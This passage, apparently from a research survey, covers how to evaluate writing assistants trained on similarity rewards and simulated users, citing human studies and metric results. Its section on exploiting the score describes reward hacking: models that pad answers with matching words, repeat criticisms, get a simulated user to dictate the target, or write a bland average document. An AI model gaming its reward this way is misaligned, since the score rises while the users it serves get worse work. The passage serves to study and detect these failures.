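Suh and colleagues tested the same assistants with new simulated users and with people. Their reward was a judge's rating, so the results are about the simulated user, not the similarity score. One assistant's rating rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing model used in its training. Its rating rose from 60.9 to 72.9 with a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages, a gain 60% as large.

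The trained assistant had no clear advantage with people. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write blog posts, stories or personal statements, choosing between two assistants' replies at every turn. They chose the trained assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, plus or minus about 4 points. An assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Testing with a new simulated user can therefore expose a problem but can't rule one out.

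### A second metric

The seventh test scores the same final products with a metric not used in training, to identify gains that exist only on the trained metric. The concern is *over-optimisation*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a reward that keeps improving while quality, measured by separate evaluations or human judgement, eventually gets worse.

For a writing assistant trained on ROUGE-L, the second metric could be a program that checks the draft against the facts in the author's notes. For ColBench, it could be the block-match and position scores from Design2Code. Zhou and colleagues measured both their average score and their win rate with CLIP, so neither is a second metric. Rescoring their 500 final pages with the Design2Code scores would require no new training.

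Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about overlap rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with several rewards to respond to open-ended questions and instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
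| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT, a small model trained on quality ratings | 3.98 | 3.74 |

Both similarity rewards made both models worse. When the smaller model was trained with ROUGE-L as the reward, the share of its answers graded at least 4 fell from 39% to 9%. In BLEUBERI, by contrast, Chang and colleagues improved models by rewarding BLEU.

The reference answers may explain the difference. In the later study, some came from a Reddit forum and others from an older OpenAI model. When Li, Chang and colleagues trained the models to reproduce these references directly, the grades fell to 2.59 for the larger model and 2.57 for the smaller one, lower than after training on ROUGE-L. A model that learns to imitate mediocre answers should get mediocre grades. The same could happen with Medium articles, whose quality nobody in the three writing studies seems to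 have checked. GPT-4 also tends to grade longer answers higher, which may have exaggerated the fall in grades.

There is less evidence for images. Liu and colleagues ran the closest experiment to training on CLIP, using the image model DINO instead. The reward rose quickly and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model exploiting it. The plateau alone can't show that, because a reward also levels off as it nears its maximum. The separate evaluations are more informative. Training on DINO made tables worse but improved charts for both Qwen3-VL-8B and VinciCoder-8B, whose chart score rose from 67.4 to 72.5. It remains unknown whether training on CLIP would harm or help web pages.

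### How training can exploit the score

Training reinforces any habit that raises the score, including habits that have nothing to do with the user. The simplest is matching the typical length and genre of the targets, which would raise both the no-interaction baseline and the score against wrong targets. Zeng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but without the second test, nobody knows how much of their gain this habit explains.

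An assistant could also learn to get the simulated user to dictate the target text by asking questions such as "How would you begin the article?" The search for copied phrases would detect the dictated text, and the score would fall sharply if the simulated user gave no useful answers. Researchers have observed simulated users leaking parts of the target, but the claim that training makes assistants seek these leaks is still a prediction.

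An assistant that stops at a safe average is harder to detect, because it may hold a normal conversation and then write a document that would suit almost anyone. One check pairs the same opening request with two quite different targets. If the two final products are much more alike than the targets, the assistant is ignoring what distinguishes the users. Readers would probably also find the documents bland. This exploit follows from the arithmetic of expected scores, but no experiment has yet shown it with hidden articles.

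Padding is the best-documented exploit, although the evidence comes from related rewards. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model named the emotions in a video and was rewarded for matching a list of emotion words. It learned to write long answers full of such words, since each extra word was another chance of a match and the metric did not penalize synonyms. The researchers then added a length penalty.

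*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports something similar for a model that criticises answers. When the researchers rewarded the model for recall (the share of human criticisms that it also made), it wrote far too many criticisms and did worse on benchmarks. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually repeated the same criticisms at great length. They then instructed the program that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first.

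Neither trick transfers directly to the writing rewards, because BLEU and ROUGE-L both penalise words that don't match the target. Padding could still raise the score of a draft much shorter than its target, because the draft's length caps its score and extra text raises that cap.

| Way to raise the score | Where it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length and genre | No-interaction baseline, wrong targets | Fits the published results, but not measured separately |
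| Dictation | Copied phrases, a user that answers nothing useful | Leaks observed, but a learned habit only predicted |
| A safe average | Two targets for one request, human readers | Predicted |
| Padding | Length, a second metric | Observed with related rewards |

### Human readers

The last test is the most expensive and can take two forms. In one, readers who have the author's notes judge which of two documents better serves what the author wanted. This tests only whether a higher score means a better result for that author, and it would be worrying if readers preferred the lower-scoring document about half the time. In the other, people use the assistant for their own work, which tests whether it helps anyone outside the simulation.

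Wu and colleagues used the second form to test CollabLLM. They recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Participants first chose a topic and answered questions about it to form a rough plan, which the assistant didn't see. They then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant and rated the conversation after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

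Documents written with CollabLLM got an average quality rating of 8.50. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated their document "very good" (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model. CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than the untrained model's users, a difference of about three minutes in an average half-hour session. They spent 15.6% less time than users of the proactive prompt, perhaps because that assistant asked more unnecessary questions.

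The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the untrained model. At those sizes, the gap of 17.6 points in "very good" ratings is 1.95 times its standard error, just under the usual threshold of 2. The gap in engagement is clearer, at 2.4 standard errors. The shares who rated their document at least "good" were almost equal, at 91.4% for CollabLLM and 88.5% for the untrained model. The 17.6% rise in user satisfaction that Wu and colleagues report in their abstract seems to be the gap in "very good" ratings, which would make it a difference in percentage points.

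The study is good evidence for CollabLLM's training method as a whole because the participants were real people with their own plans and didn't know which assistant they had. Its results also match the simulated results on engagement, where training had changed the assistant most.

It can't validate the similarity score, however. No participant had a hidden target, so the study couldn't test whether documents closer to a target were better. The reward also included the judge's rating of interactivity and the penalty for length. Either could have made the assistant more engaging and quicker to use, even if BLEU had contributed nothing. The participants also rated documents they had just helped to write, and a pleasant conversation may have made them more generous than an outside reader would be.

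Researchers could find out what BLEU contributed by training two assistants that differ only in whether the reward includes BLEU, and repeating the study with both. The new study would have to be larger, because detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in "very good" ratings with 80% probability takes about 385 people per group.

One way to test the similarity score, which none of the published studies has tried, is to put people in the simulated user's place. Each participant would read a finished article, put it away, and try to get something equally satisfactory from the assistant. The participant would then rate the result, and a program would score its similarity to the article. The score would pass the test if it rose with the ratings across many documents.
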